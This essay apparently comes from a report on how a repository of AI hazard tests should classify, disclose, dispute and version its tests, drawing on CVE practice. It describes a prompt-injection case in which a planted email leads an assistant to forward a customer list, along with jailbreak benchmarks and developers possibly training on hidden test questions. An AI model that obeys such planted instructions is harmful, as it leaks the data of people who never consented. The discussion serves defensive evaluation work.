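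Reclassification can also change which assistant looks safer. Suppose a second assistant failed 6 of the original 100 privacy tests, and none of those 6 moved. Its failure rate rises from 6% to 7.5%. It now looks three times as dangerous on privacy as the first assistant, though it looked safer before the change.

The effect on an overall score depends on how the repository calculates the score. Suppose the fraud category originally had 20 tests, all of which the first assistant passed. After the move it has 40 tests and 8 failures, a 20% failure rate. If the overall score counts every test equally, it stays at 10 failures in 120 tests, or 8.3%. But if it is the average of the two category rates, it rises from 5% to 11.25%.

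CWE's annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses has a similar problem, because MITRE ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are, which depends on the types people assign to vulnerabilities. In 2025 MITRE stopped converting these types to a smaller set before ranking them, so a weakness could have moved up or down that year without becoming more or less common.

### Permanent numbers, conversion tables and dated scores

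A repository should give every category a permanent number and never reuse it. If editors find tests in the wrong category but the definition is sound, they can move the tests and keep the number. If they want to change what the category means, they should retire the number and issue new ones, as MITRE did with CWE-613. Otherwise two reports could give scores for "category 7" that measure different hazards.

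Each new version of the classification should come with a table that links old categories to new ones. If editors rename a category or merge two, a program can use the table to convert the old results, because every test in an old category goes to the same new one. If they split a category, the table has to list where each test went. For hidden tests, editors can avoid revealing the contents by publishing only the number of tests that moved between each pair of categories.

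The repository should also publish every category score with the date of the classification used, for example "privacy, 2.5%, classification of July 2027". If it keeps the result of each test, it can recalculate earlier scores when the classification changes, without running any assistant again. It should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least one release. Readers would then see that the assistant's privacy failures were 10% under the old classification and 2.5% under the new one, and that both figures come from the same answers.

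Developers would be tempted to quote whichever figure is lower. The repository can't prevent this, but it can state which classification is current and require anyone using its name in advertising to give the date. It should also save changes for scheduled releases, since a category that changes every month would soon have too many versions to follow. Urgent corrections can be an exception. In January 2026, MITRE released an unscheduled version of CWE solely to fix incorrect relationships in one view, and gave it its own number, 4.19.1, so that users could tell exactly what had changed.

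## What to publish when a test is itself dangerous

After editors number and classify a test, they have to decide how much of it to publish. The CVE Program's rules leave little choice. Numbering authorities must reject the number of any vulnerability that stays private, and they must link every record to at least one public page about the vulnerability, which readers should be able to open without registering or logging in. A test repository that copied these rules would have to publish even the questions that check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

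### Why CVE can insist on publication

Publishing a software flaw helps the people exposed to it. Once companies learned that the Chrome flaw was really in the libwebp library, they could look for other programs that contained it and update them. Even without a fix, a company can often switch off the faulty feature. Under CVE's rules, authorities number vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available.

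The rules require the public page to support the basic facts in the record, such as the product and the type of fault, but the page doesn't have to include a working attack. An authority may offer further details under stricter terms.

The safe part of a hazard test is harder to separate from the dangerous part because running the test requires the attack. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the questions may show readers what to look for, and the answer key may be even more dangerous.

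Fixes are also less certain. A software company can often correct a few lines of code, but Cattell and colleagues point out that the developer of a faulty model may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. A developer that hosts its own model can at least change the safeguards for everyone at once. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of its dangerous biology questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, after changes to the model's safeguards. Nobody can do this for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, so a published attack on one will keep working on the copies people already have. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives this as one reason for caution about disclosure.

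Finally, publishing tests contaminates them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Repositories can reduce accidental contamination. *BetterBench* (2024) recommends adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test files in their training data and remove them. Repositories can also encrypt the files and publish the key, which keeps out ordinary web crawlers. Neither method stops a developer that wants to train on the tests.

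### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have a standard way to handle the dangerous period before a fix, called coordinated disclosure. CVE doesn't require it, but its rules list the usual elements. A typical case has four steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The supplier confirms the flaw, and both sides agree to an embargo, a period in which neither makes it public.
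3. The supplier develops and releases a fix.
4. Both sides publish on an agreed date, and the numbering authority publishes the CVE record.

For the Copilot flaw, 63 days passed between Microsoft reserving the number and publishing the record.

An embargo needs a deadline, or a supplier could postpone publication forever. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits the embargo on software flaws found by Anthropic's model to 90 plus 45 days from the day Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, partly because people were checking the most severe findings before reporting them.

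Cattell and colleagues proposed extending this process to AI, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. The developer first publishes a detailed statement of the model's purpose and limits, so that reports can be judged against it. This statement can expand to cover common uses that the developer didn't foresee. The finder then submits statistical evidence, an automated process helps reproduce the problem, and an independent panel settles disagreements.

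For the email attack, a finder might report that an assistant forwarded the customer list in 7 of 100 runs, and give the settings. If the developer's statement requires the assistant to ignore instructions in incoming mail, the report clearly describes a flaw. Without such a statement, the developer could argue that the assistant was following instructions. Organisers tried a process like this at the DEF CON 32 security conference, where participants filed reports through a dedicated platform and a panel heard disputes.

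### FLARE-AI: one report for many developers

An attack on one AI model often works on others, so the person who finds it may have to warn several companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Coordinating that many companies is difficult even after the forms are done. Suppose the email attack works on twelve companies' assistants, and each company has a 90% chance of fixing it before the embargo ends. If these chances are independent, there is only a 28% chance that all twelve will be ready. If each company also has a 2% chance of leaking the attack, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. An embargo that ends only when every company is ready could therefore last a very long time. It would be better to set the date in advance and then publish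 a description of the attack without its exact wording.

FLARE-AI is an open-source system for sending one report to many recipients. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems. These required reporters to fill in between 4 and 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to their competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They then collected feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators, incident databases and universities.

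A FLARE-AI report begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The basic report identifies the system and describes the flaw and its effects. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, supporting files and any plans to disclose it publicly. Recipients told the team that they need to know about those plans to decide what is urgent, but only two of the 12 existing forms included a question about them.

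FLARE-AI suggests suitable developers, security bodies such as CISA, and public databases such as AVID and the AI Incident Database, but the reporter chooses who receives the report. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

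If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the form blocks the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. A test repository needs a similar rule, because restricting access would not make it lawful to store such material.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They complained about ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and the lack of a place to explain an uploaded file, and the team made changes in response. These sessions showed that the form was usable and how to improve it, but not whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. When the public demo launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

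A test repository could use a channel like this when a test exposes a danger to current users. If another message from the same family also makes the assistant leak the list, the maintainers can send that one instead of the official test. The developer then has a working example to study, and the official wording stays hidden.

### Four levels of access

A repository has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four levels would probably cover most tests:

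| Level | What the public sees | Who has the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | Everything | Anyone |
| Open description | The hazard, environment, pass rule, grader and a harmless example | The repository, which runs the test for others |
| Vetted access | The broad hazard, how experts reviewed the test, and the scores | Approved organisations that have signed an agreement |
| Single evaluator | That the test exists, its broad hazard, and the scores | One evaluator, which gives no copies to anyone |

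A competent tester could use an open description to write a similar test without seeing the original. At the two most restricted levels, the public record should be too general to make this possible.

Some organisations already sort their material in a similar way. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an AI model, divides biology and chemistry evaluations into public ones, private ones on dual-use capabilities, and private ones on high-risk capabilities. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) describes a CVE-style registry of the ways attackers exploit people. Researchers and defenders who verify their identity can see the attack patterns, which attackers mostly know already. Profiles of what makes people vulnerable go only to vetted organisations such as banks and victim-support groups, because fraudsters could choose targets using the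 same profiles that help charities find people at risk. Users must keep access logs and can lose their access.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests choosing a level by asking whether the information merely documents a weakness or makes it materially easier to exploit. Editors should consider how severe the weakness is, whether anyone can patch it, whether the attack transfers to other models, and how easily somebody could use the attack at scale. Overall results, broad types of attack, scoring methods and sanitised examples may be safe to publish.

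### SciHazard and BioTIER

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) released their full dataset of 2,400 harmful and 600 harmless questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and linked to it in the abstract. They defend this by saying that they used only knowledge already available on the internet.

This defence has some merit. A question doesn't contain its answer, and a determined attacker can write questions without help. Release also lets outsiders check the work, which seems especially useful here because three AI models assigned most of the severity ratings by majority vote.

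But the benchmark's own scoring method suggests that dangerous information can still do harm after it becomes public. If a model answers a question, its score is:

score = severity × (executability + net-new risk) / 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5. Executability, from 1 to 4, measures whether somebody could act on the answer. Net-new risk, also from 1 to 4, measures how much the answer adds to what people could readily find elsewhere. For a question with severity 4, a fully workable answer scores 4 if it adds a great deal to public knowledge, and still scores 2.5 if it adds nothing.

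Li and colleagues also allow a high net-new rating for an answer that combines scattered public facts into something usable. They apply this reasoning to answers, but a large, organised set of questions could similarly help a reader who doesn't know what to ask, though it's hard to say how much. It therefore seems safest to loosen access restrictions on a test when its information is already public, but not to remove them for that reason alone.

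The two ratings would also help editors choose an access level. Li and colleagues' three expert raters scored 0.81 on executability and 0.77 on net-new risk, on a measure of agreement similar to kappa, but only 0.57 on a single overall harm rating. Editors might agree more often if they rated executability and net-new risk separately than if they asked only whether a test was "too dangerous to publish". They should treat graded answers as more sensitive than test questions, since the grades show which answers would work.

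BioTIER, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is much more restricted. It has 398 questions that a model should refuse when the general public asks them, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues post results in a public tracker, but share the data only on request, with organisations that have a record of AI safety research.

Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive of the 52 models they tested gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 dangerous questions (95%), which could support either releasing or withholding the questions. Supporters of release could argue that hiding the questions is pointless if an available model will answer almost all of them. Opponents could reply that having such a model available makes a good list of questions more valuable to an attacker. The second argument seems stronger for the most dangerous topics, although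 the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct.

### Hiding tests from the public and from developers

BioTIER's restrictions are meant mainly to prevent misuse. They do less to prevent contamination, because AI developers can get the questions to test models before release. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train on the questions, and withhold some to detect this.

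Suppose a model refuses 95% of 400 shared questions but only 85% of 100 similar questions that its developer has never seen. The difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have trained on the shared questions. This comparison works only if the two sets were equally difficult, so the maintainers should divide the questions between them at random.

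An evaluator who refuses to share a test can still expose it by running it. Trask and colleagues note that testing a hosted model usually means sending the prompts to the developer as readable text. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, but they can't rule out an accidental leak into training data. AILuminate's hidden prompts, for example, would face this risk whenever MLCommons tested a hosted model this way.

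Trask and colleagues tried a technical solution using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The evaluator and the developer first check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave to confirm that it is what they agreed to run. The evaluator then sends in the prompts, and the developer sends in the model. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall results, and shuts down, so neither side sees the other's material.

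The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some of AILuminate's private prompts and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. The result is promising, but it covers only one fairly small model. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had one fewer independent company to rely on. If only overall results leave the enclave, nobody can read the model's responses to check the grader. A repository would have to test its grader thoroughly beforehand, or let an approved auditor read a sample of them.

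### What secrecy costs

Hidden tests are harder to correct. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it had the questions. If the makers had kept them all secret, outsiders would have had to trust the makers' own audits.

Secrecy also gives some evaluators an advantage over others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses benchmark scores as a proxy for how much models would help someone do harm, partly because its evaluators lacked access to restricted datasets such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Granting access based on an organisation's track record is hardest on new groups and those in countries where few people know the repository's staff. A shared system in which approved evaluators submit models and get back scores would help groups that can't get the tests themselves.

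Vetting doesn't guarantee safety either. In discussing how biologists might get access to less restricted AI models, Marshall and colleagues list several problems that would also affect a test repository. People can share passwords or impersonate others, and it is much easier to verify someone's identity than their intentions.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to check when a test is restricted. Several AI companies helped to pay for BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues say that the funders had no role in writing the questions or analysing the results, but most readers can't examine the questions. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it removed some text that could increase the risk of misuse or was commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be legitimate, but a reader can't tell from that notice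 alone which one applies to a particular gap. A test repository should state a reason for each restriction, and shouldn't hide a test because its results embarrass a developer.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that publication is irreversible. A repository can open a restricted test later, but it can't recall one that people have copied. Editors who are unsure should therefore start with the more restrictive level. Tests could then easily stay hidden out of habit, so each restriction should have a review date. Whoever controls access should also publish how many requests they accept and refuse.

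### Proving that a hidden test existed

Outsiders may worry that an evaluator changed a hidden test after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash can address this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

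The repository could use it as follows:

1. Before testing any system, the maintainers put the prompts, environment, pass rule and grader into one file and add a long random number.
2. They publish the file's hash on a dated public page and keep the file private.
3. Later, they show the file to an auditor, or to everyone if it is safe to do so.
4. The auditor calculates the hash again. If it matches, the file existed on that date and nobody has altered it since.

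Without the random number, a developer who had a rough idea of the planted email could hash a million likely versions and see whether any matched.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their private reports on software flaws they couldn't yet disclose, and promised to replace each hash with a link to the report after disclosure. Readers will then be able to confirm that Anthropic had the reports when it said it did.

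A hash doesn't show that a test is good, or that the evaluator used that file in the official run. *TRUCE* (2024) addresses the second problem by requiring the benchmark's owner to prove cryptographically that it ran the test set it committed to. If the test runs in a secure enclave, the enclave can check this directly. An evaluator could also publish hashes for ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results. The repository should therefore number its hashes and account for all of them.

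Hashing each test separately lets an auditor check a hidden collection without seeing all of it. Suppose 50 of a release's 1,000 hidden tests are faulty. After the maintainers publish the hashes, an auditor picks 50 tests at random, reads them and checks that they match their hashes. The auditor has a 93% chance of seeing at least one faulty test, and the maintainers can't replace the faulty ones after learning which tests the auditor chose.

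In *Hashmarks* (2023), an evaluator publishes the questions with a hash of each correct answer, so that anyone can check a model's answer without an answer key. The questions must be safe to publish, and people must write each answer in exactly the same way. The method also works poorly for short answers, because a computer can find them by trying every plausible word. *Hashmarks* calls the balance between checking knowledge and spreading it "imperfect".

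### The email test and a biological-weapons test

The email test belongs at the "open description" level. Attackers have known they can plant instructions in email since the Copilot attack became public, so describing the test helps them little. The repository can publish the simulated mailbox, the pass rule, the grader and a practice message that no longer works on current assistants. It should keep the official messages private, mainly to prevent contamination. If a message still works on assistants in use, only the affected developers should receive it during the embargo.

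A test of biological-weapons knowledge should be available only to vetted organisations, or remain with a single evaluator if the questions are especially sensitive. The public record can include the number of questions, the question writers' qualifications, the review process, the overall scores and a hash of the test. Marshall and colleagues, for instance, report that 15 experts with PhDs wrote BioTIER's questions and that each question went through three rounds of review.

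Detailed results need the same protection as the questions. Marshall and colleagues found one theme on which nearly all the models had weak safeguards. Developers need to know what such a theme is, but a public repository shouldn't identify it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts can also reveal hazardous information. It suggests removing sensitive passages that aren't essential to the findings and restricting access to high-risk reports.

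When the repository retires a release, it can publish the old email messages if they no longer work on assistants in use. Contamination won't matter once nobody uses the messages for official scores. The biological questions should stay restricted, because retiring them doesn't make the knowledge less dangerous.

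## Disputes, corrections and withdrawals

Some tests will turn out to be wrong after passing review and producing scores. A developer whose assistant fails the email test may claim that the test is wrong, and the repository needs a fair way to check. CVE often faces similar complaints from software suppliers who deny that a published flaw is real.

### "Disputed" and "rejected"

A CVE record marked "disputed" stays visible. Whoever adds the mark must explain the disagreement in the record, and members of the CVE Program must show both the mark and the explanation wherever they display the record. The mark can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

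"Rejected" means that the authority has withdrawn the record. The record keeps its number and gives a reason, as a retired CWE entry does. GCVE (2025) has a copy of one rejected record, CVE-2025-66478, which GitHub reserved for a flaw in the web framework Next.js and rejected about 25 hours later. It contains little more than the number, some dates, a statement that it is a duplicate, and a pointer to the record that replaced it. Authorities can also reject a record because it has the wrong number or no vulnerability exists.

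Many errors need neither label. Authorities should correct information that is materially wrong. For other updates, they should weigh the effort against the age of the record and the value of the new information.

### How a dispute moves up

CVE has a separate policy for disputes. The current version, 2.0, took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. In version 1.0, the CVE Program (2022) set out a route from the numbering authority to the Council of Roots, a body made up of the programme's Roots:

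1. The objector sends the numbering authority its reasons, preferably with evidence such as engineering findings.
2. The authority acknowledges the dispute within three business days and decides it within another five. It can take longer, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the dispute may go to the Root.
3. An objector who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Root and then to the top-level Root, which follow the same procedure.
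4. The Council of Roots can then choose to take the case. If it does, its decision is final. Otherwise the top-level Root's decision stands.

If all four levels used their full eight business days, a dispute would last 32 business days, or more than six weeks. When a dispute was valid but the authority refused to change its record, the authority of last resort marked the record "disputed" and gave the reasons. A record could also be marked "disputed" when a researcher and a supplier disagreed and the evidence was inconclusive.

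For a time, the top of this structure had little formal basis. On 10 July 2024 the CVE Board (2024) noted that it had never formally approved the policy. Two weeks later the Board noted that the Council of Roots had no charter, although the policy gave it authority. By May 2025 a revised policy was almost finished, with community and legal input, according to the CVE Board (2025). Before its first dispute, a test repository should decide who has the final say, since a developer that loses will look for reasons to question the decision.

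### Two disputes under the current policy

The first case involves curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers are a numbering authority. In December 2025 they fixed a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate. They decided not to give it a CVE number because an attacker could exploit it only if the address began with a stray dot and several other unlikely conditions held. They estimate that curl's library is installed about 30 billion times and that every CVE number creates work for security teams around the world. The person who reported the bug disagreed and took the case to MITRE.

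According to *a CVE dispute* on daniel.haxx.se, the dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. The maintainers explained their decision and sent a link to the public discussion. MITRE asked for their reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and they gave almost the same answer each time. On 24 June, 134 days after the dispute arrived, MITRE agreed with curl and called its own decision final.

The other case had the opposite result. The CVE Program's Board minutes for 7 January 2026 describe a supplier that didn't consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second numbering authority disputed this on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two in contact, and the second authority eventually published a record.

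The Board used this case to discuss problems with the process. Disputes depend heavily on email threads between several organisations, which makes a case's status and history hard to track. Participants also said that people misunderstand the 72-hour limit for assigning a number. The clock is meant to start when somebody determines that the flaw is a vulnerability, not when a researcher reports it. The confusion is understandable because CVE's rules contain several 72-hour limits with different starting points.

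Tracking disputes is an old problem. In a message to the CVE Board's mailing list (CVE Program, 2017), someone proposed marking disputed entries and logging who disputed them, when and why. In October 2025, the Board asked a working group to list all open disputed records, which suggests that it didn't already have such a list. According to the CVE Program's minutes, members also disagreed about records that stay disputed permanently. Some wanted a group with multiple perspectives to make a final decision, while others preferred to keep both views in the record so that users could judge for themselves.

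### What runZero's count shows

In January 2026 Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member, counted disputed and rejected CVE records for the security company runZero. The records don't come with an easily readable history, so he wrote a script to reconstruct it from the programme's public files. The table shows the results from runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), grouped by the year in each CVE number.

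| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Rejected | 603 | 737 | 1,648 |
| – before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |
| – after publication, with no dispute mark | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| – after a dispute mark | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Still marked disputed | 126 | 105 | 120 |

About 94% of the rejected 2025 numbers had never been published. Beardsley attributes these rejections mostly to housekeeping, such as an authority reserving a number and then finding that the flaw was a duplicate. Authorities withdrew only 103 records after publication, or about 0.25% of the total.

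A dispute mark doesn't reliably predict that a record will be withdrawn. Of the records from 2025 that were still disputed or had been rejected after a dispute, authorities had rejected 13%, compared with 44% for 2024.

The number of disputed CVE records doesn't show how many records are wrong. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are basically sound, or because the process is so tiresome that few people bother. He also suggests, not very seriously, that authorities may suppress them. The 120 disputed records could be nearly all the doubtful ones, but if only one doubtful record in ten attracts an objection, there would be about 1,200 doubtful records. The count also leaves out disputes that ended when the record was corrected and the disputed mark removed, and disputes like curl's, where the flaw never got a CVE number.

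A test repository would have the same difficulty if it judged its quality by complaints. It should publish how many disputes it receives, how many succeed and how long they take, but only its random audits can show roughly how many tests are faulty.

### Four complaints about the email test

Suppose a developer's assistant forwards the customer list, and the developer says the test is unfair. The complaint could mean four things, and the repository shouldn't send them all to the same people. The suggested deadlines below start once the repository acknowledges the complaint, which it should do within three business days, as in CVE's 2022 policy.

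| Complaint | Who decides | Main evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is broken | A maintainer who didn't admit the test | Environment logs and a new run | 5 business days |
| The grader is wrong | Two reviewers with no model in the comparison | Full transcripts | 10 business days |
| The norm is contested | A panel including users and outside specialists | The product's stated purpose, the law and what users expect | 30 business days |
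| The test is no longer relevant | The editors of the next release | How current assistants work | Next release |

The test may be broken. Perhaps the simulated mailbox showed the planted message as if the assistant's owner had written it, so the assistant had no way to know that the instruction came from an outsider. The two scripts that check whether a test can be passed and failed wouldn't expose this, because neither checks who sent a message. A maintainer would have to look at exactly what the assistant received. If the developer is right, the maintainer should withdraw the test from the release's official scores for every assistant.

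A recorded failure may be a grader error. For example, the grader may flag the words "customer list" in an assistant's warning to its owner. Reviewers should label the transcripts without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they find an error, the maintainers should fix the grader and rerun it on every assistant's stored responses. Suppose two assistants each have 10 recorded failures, 4 of which are grader errors. If the maintainers correct only the complaining developer's results, its assistant will have 6 recorded failures and the other will have 10, although each has 6 real failures.

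A developer may accept a test's result but dispute the norm behind it. For example, it may admit that its assistant forwarded a list of people, but say that customers buy the assistant to act on requests that arrive by email. Running the test again can't settle this. The panel should compare the claim with what the developer told customers before the test, since a purpose stated only after a failure isn't very persuasive. It should also consider the people named on the list, who never agreed to the developer's terms. If the panel remains divided for good reasons, the editors should mark the test "disputed", publish both arguments, and give the score with and without the test.

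CVE's rules allow authorities to treat something as a new vulnerability because attitudes have changed, as they did towards sending data unencrypted. If a consensus develops about a doubtful kind of issue, the programme must consider updating its rules, but it can't apply the changes to existing records. A test repository should likewise introduce a new norm in its next release and leave earlier verdicts unchanged.

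To argue that the test is no longer relevant, the developer might show that current assistants can't email a new address without the owner's approval, so a planted instruction alone can't cause the leak. Showing that every current assistant passes isn't enough. If the editors agree, they should retire the test from the next release. Earlier results should stand, because they describe assistants that people were using at the time.

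The repository should allow one appeal, to people who played no part in the first decision. CVE needs more levels because it has hundreds of authorities under several Roots, but in a smaller organisation extra levels would mostly add delay. If the people deciding a case miss their deadline, the case should go to appeal automatically. All the evidence should be in one dispute file with a dated log, so that nobody has to answer the same question repeatedly. The public could see the type of complaint, the decision and the reasons, with the wording of hidden tests removed.

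### How Every Eval Ever handles conflicting results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of AI evaluation results. By 4 May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions. Nobody can edit a record after the project accepts it. The project instead handles errors through explicit corrections and retractions.

When two results conflict, the database can keep both. For example, evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because they used different software to run the test. Every Eval Ever stores both scores as valid records, and the accompanying information shows the discrepancy. Each run has its own identifier, because even two runs with the same listed settings may differ in ways nobody recorded.

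If a developer finds that its assistant fails the email test 2% of the time and an outside evaluator finds 7%, deleting either result would hide a useful disagreement. The evaluator may have given the assistant more tools, or the developer may have run a newer version. Every Eval Ever records whether a result came from the model's developer, an independent party or the contributors, and readers of hazard scores need the same information.

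Keeping both results is less useful when one is wrong. If the 7% came from the grader that flags warnings, presenting it as an equal alternative to the 2% would mislead people. Someone has to decide whether a conflict is a real difference or a mistake, and Every Eval Ever gives its core maintainers the final say on contested decisions. Maintainers can decide quickly and understand the data, but they may be judging their own earlier decision to accept a record. The paper's authors include people at IBM Research and Meta. A hazard repository would probably attract similar contributors, so it should bar anyone from deciding a dispute that affects their employer's models or a competitor's.

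### Permanence and the harm of a wrong result

If a repository could delete results without a trace, developers would press it to remove embarrassing ones, and outsiders could not tell whether it had given in. Permanent records prevent this. They also let readers of an old safety report find the result it cites, and let researchers study how often the repository makes mistakes.

A wrong result can cause harm for as long as it stays published. Suppose a customer buys only assistants that fail fewer than 5% of 200 tests. An assistant with 10 recorded failures is at exactly 5%, so it doesn't qualify. If one of those failures was a grader error, the true rate is 4.5%, and the developer has lost a sale because of that error.

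A "disputed" label is easily lost when people copy a result. JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026) describes how security scanners put pressure on a software maintainer by spreading a CVE record that the maintainer disputes. In a message published by Openwall (2025), a participant in a discussion about security reports complained that disputes "have no nuance", often stay open indefinitely, and can do damage that is hard to reverse.

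The repository can reduce this harm by keeping a result in its archive but leaving it out of rankings. While a dispute is open, the result should stay in the rankings with a label beside the number, including in downloaded files. Otherwise any developer could hide a bad score for months by complaining about it. If the complaint succeeds, the maintainers should remove the result from rankings and official scores the same day. They should keep the archived record, marked "withdrawn", with the reason and a link to any corrected result. Researchers would need this detail to learn from the mistake, and CVE leaves less of it visible in a rejected record like the Next.js one.

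Records should be permanent, with a few exceptions. If a transcript contains a real person's private data, or instructions too dangerous to keep, the maintainers should delete that content even if the verdict was right. They can still keep the record's number, the date of the deletion and a general reason for it.

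## Keeping scores comparable as the tests change

Withdrawing a faulty test makes a release more accurate, but it also changes the score of every assistant tested on that release. Adding, rewording or retiring tests also changes scores. When a developer's new model scores better than last year's, readers need to know whether the model is safer or the tests are easier.

### What can change a score

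| What changes | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tests | Editors retire the email test | Assistants that failed it score better |
| Wording | The planted message now claims to come from the company's lawyer | More assistants may obey it |
| Grader | Maintainers stop the grader flagging warnings to the owner | Vigilant assistants score better |
| Settings | Evaluators let the assistant take 30 steps instead of 10 | It has more chances to forward the list |
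| Weights | Editors count privacy tests twice | Assistants that leak data score worse |
| Contamination | The planted message gets into training data | Newer assistants pass without being safer |

Contamination changes the model, but not in the way its score suggests. The other five can change the score of an unchanged model.

No choice of settings is equally fair to every model. Abbas and colleagues point out that the best way to prompt varies by model. They compared models without special prompting for consistency, and accept that this may favour some models.

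The weights given to tests can affect a score as much as the tests themselves. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of failure by how often people make that kind of request. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful prompts and 2.2% of prompts about self-harm, so it looked about twice as bad on hate as on self-harm. Hateful requests are more common in real conversations, so after weighting it looked six times as bad.

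### Inspect Evals' two-part versions

Inspect Evals gives every task a version such as 3-A, where the number is the comparability version. Under its *Task Versioning*, contributors must raise that number whenever a change could make a model's new results incomparable with its old ones. Such changes include edits to the dataset, prompts or scoring, and bug fixes that affect results.

The letter covers the interface, meaning the options people use to run the task. Renaming an option from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" breaks old commands, so the letter goes up, but scores remain comparable. Neither the number nor the letter ever goes down, so a task at 1-C can move to 2-C or 2-D but never to 2-A. Each new version needs an entry in a public changelog.

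The software package that contains the tasks has its own version number, which could mislead people about whether scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a scorer fix as a "patch", the smallest kind of package update, even though the same fix may raise the task's comparability version.

MLE-bench shows how quickly these changes can add up. It tests whether AI agents can do machine learning work, using old competitions from the website Kaggle. The changelog in Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench* starts the new numbering at 2-A on 16 February 2026. The comparability version then rose five times:

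| Version | Date (2026) | Change that raised the number |
|---|---|---|
| 3-A | 19 February | Dropped a competition that was no longer available |
| 4-B | 26 February | Raised the time limit to six minutes |
| 5-B | 18 March | Fixed the version of the original benchmark's code used in the test environment |
| 6-D | 24 March | Switched to a different version of that code |
| 7-E | 21 April | Replaced the default agent |

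These changes took just over nine weeks. A developer who tested one model in mid-February and its successor in late April would have used noticeably different tests with the same name. For example, the new default agent sends the model a reminder to submit its work, which may lead models to submit earlier, according to the changelog.

Someone still has to judge which changes affect results. On 9 April, maintainers fixed a bug that let simultaneous runs overwrite each other's hardware settings, but they raised only the letter in the test's version. The bug could presumably have affected some scores, so a stricter maintainer might have raised the number too.

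A higher version number doesn't show how much scores have changed. In an example from Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, GPT-4o scored above the median in 45.5% of competitions at version 3-A and 59.1% at 4-B. The guide attributes the increase to a longer time limit, but each figure has a standard error of about 10.5 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the difference of 13.6 points has a margin of error of 29 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

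Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests comparing an old model with a new one by running the old model on the new version of the task, or the new model on the old version. Both options cost money, and sometimes neither is possible. The old model's developer may have withdrawn it, and older versions of MLE-bench include competitions whose rules new users can no longer accept.

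### When the totals and the shared tests disagree

Suppose release 1 of a hazard repository has 2,000 tests. For release 2, editors keep 1,500 of them and add 1,000. Model A was tested on release 1 and Model B on release 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kept tests | 120 failures (8%) | 90 failures (6%) |
| 500 dropped tests | 80 failures (16%) | Not run |
| 1,000 new tests | Not run | 280 failures (28%) |
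| Total | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 370 of 2,500 (14.8%) |

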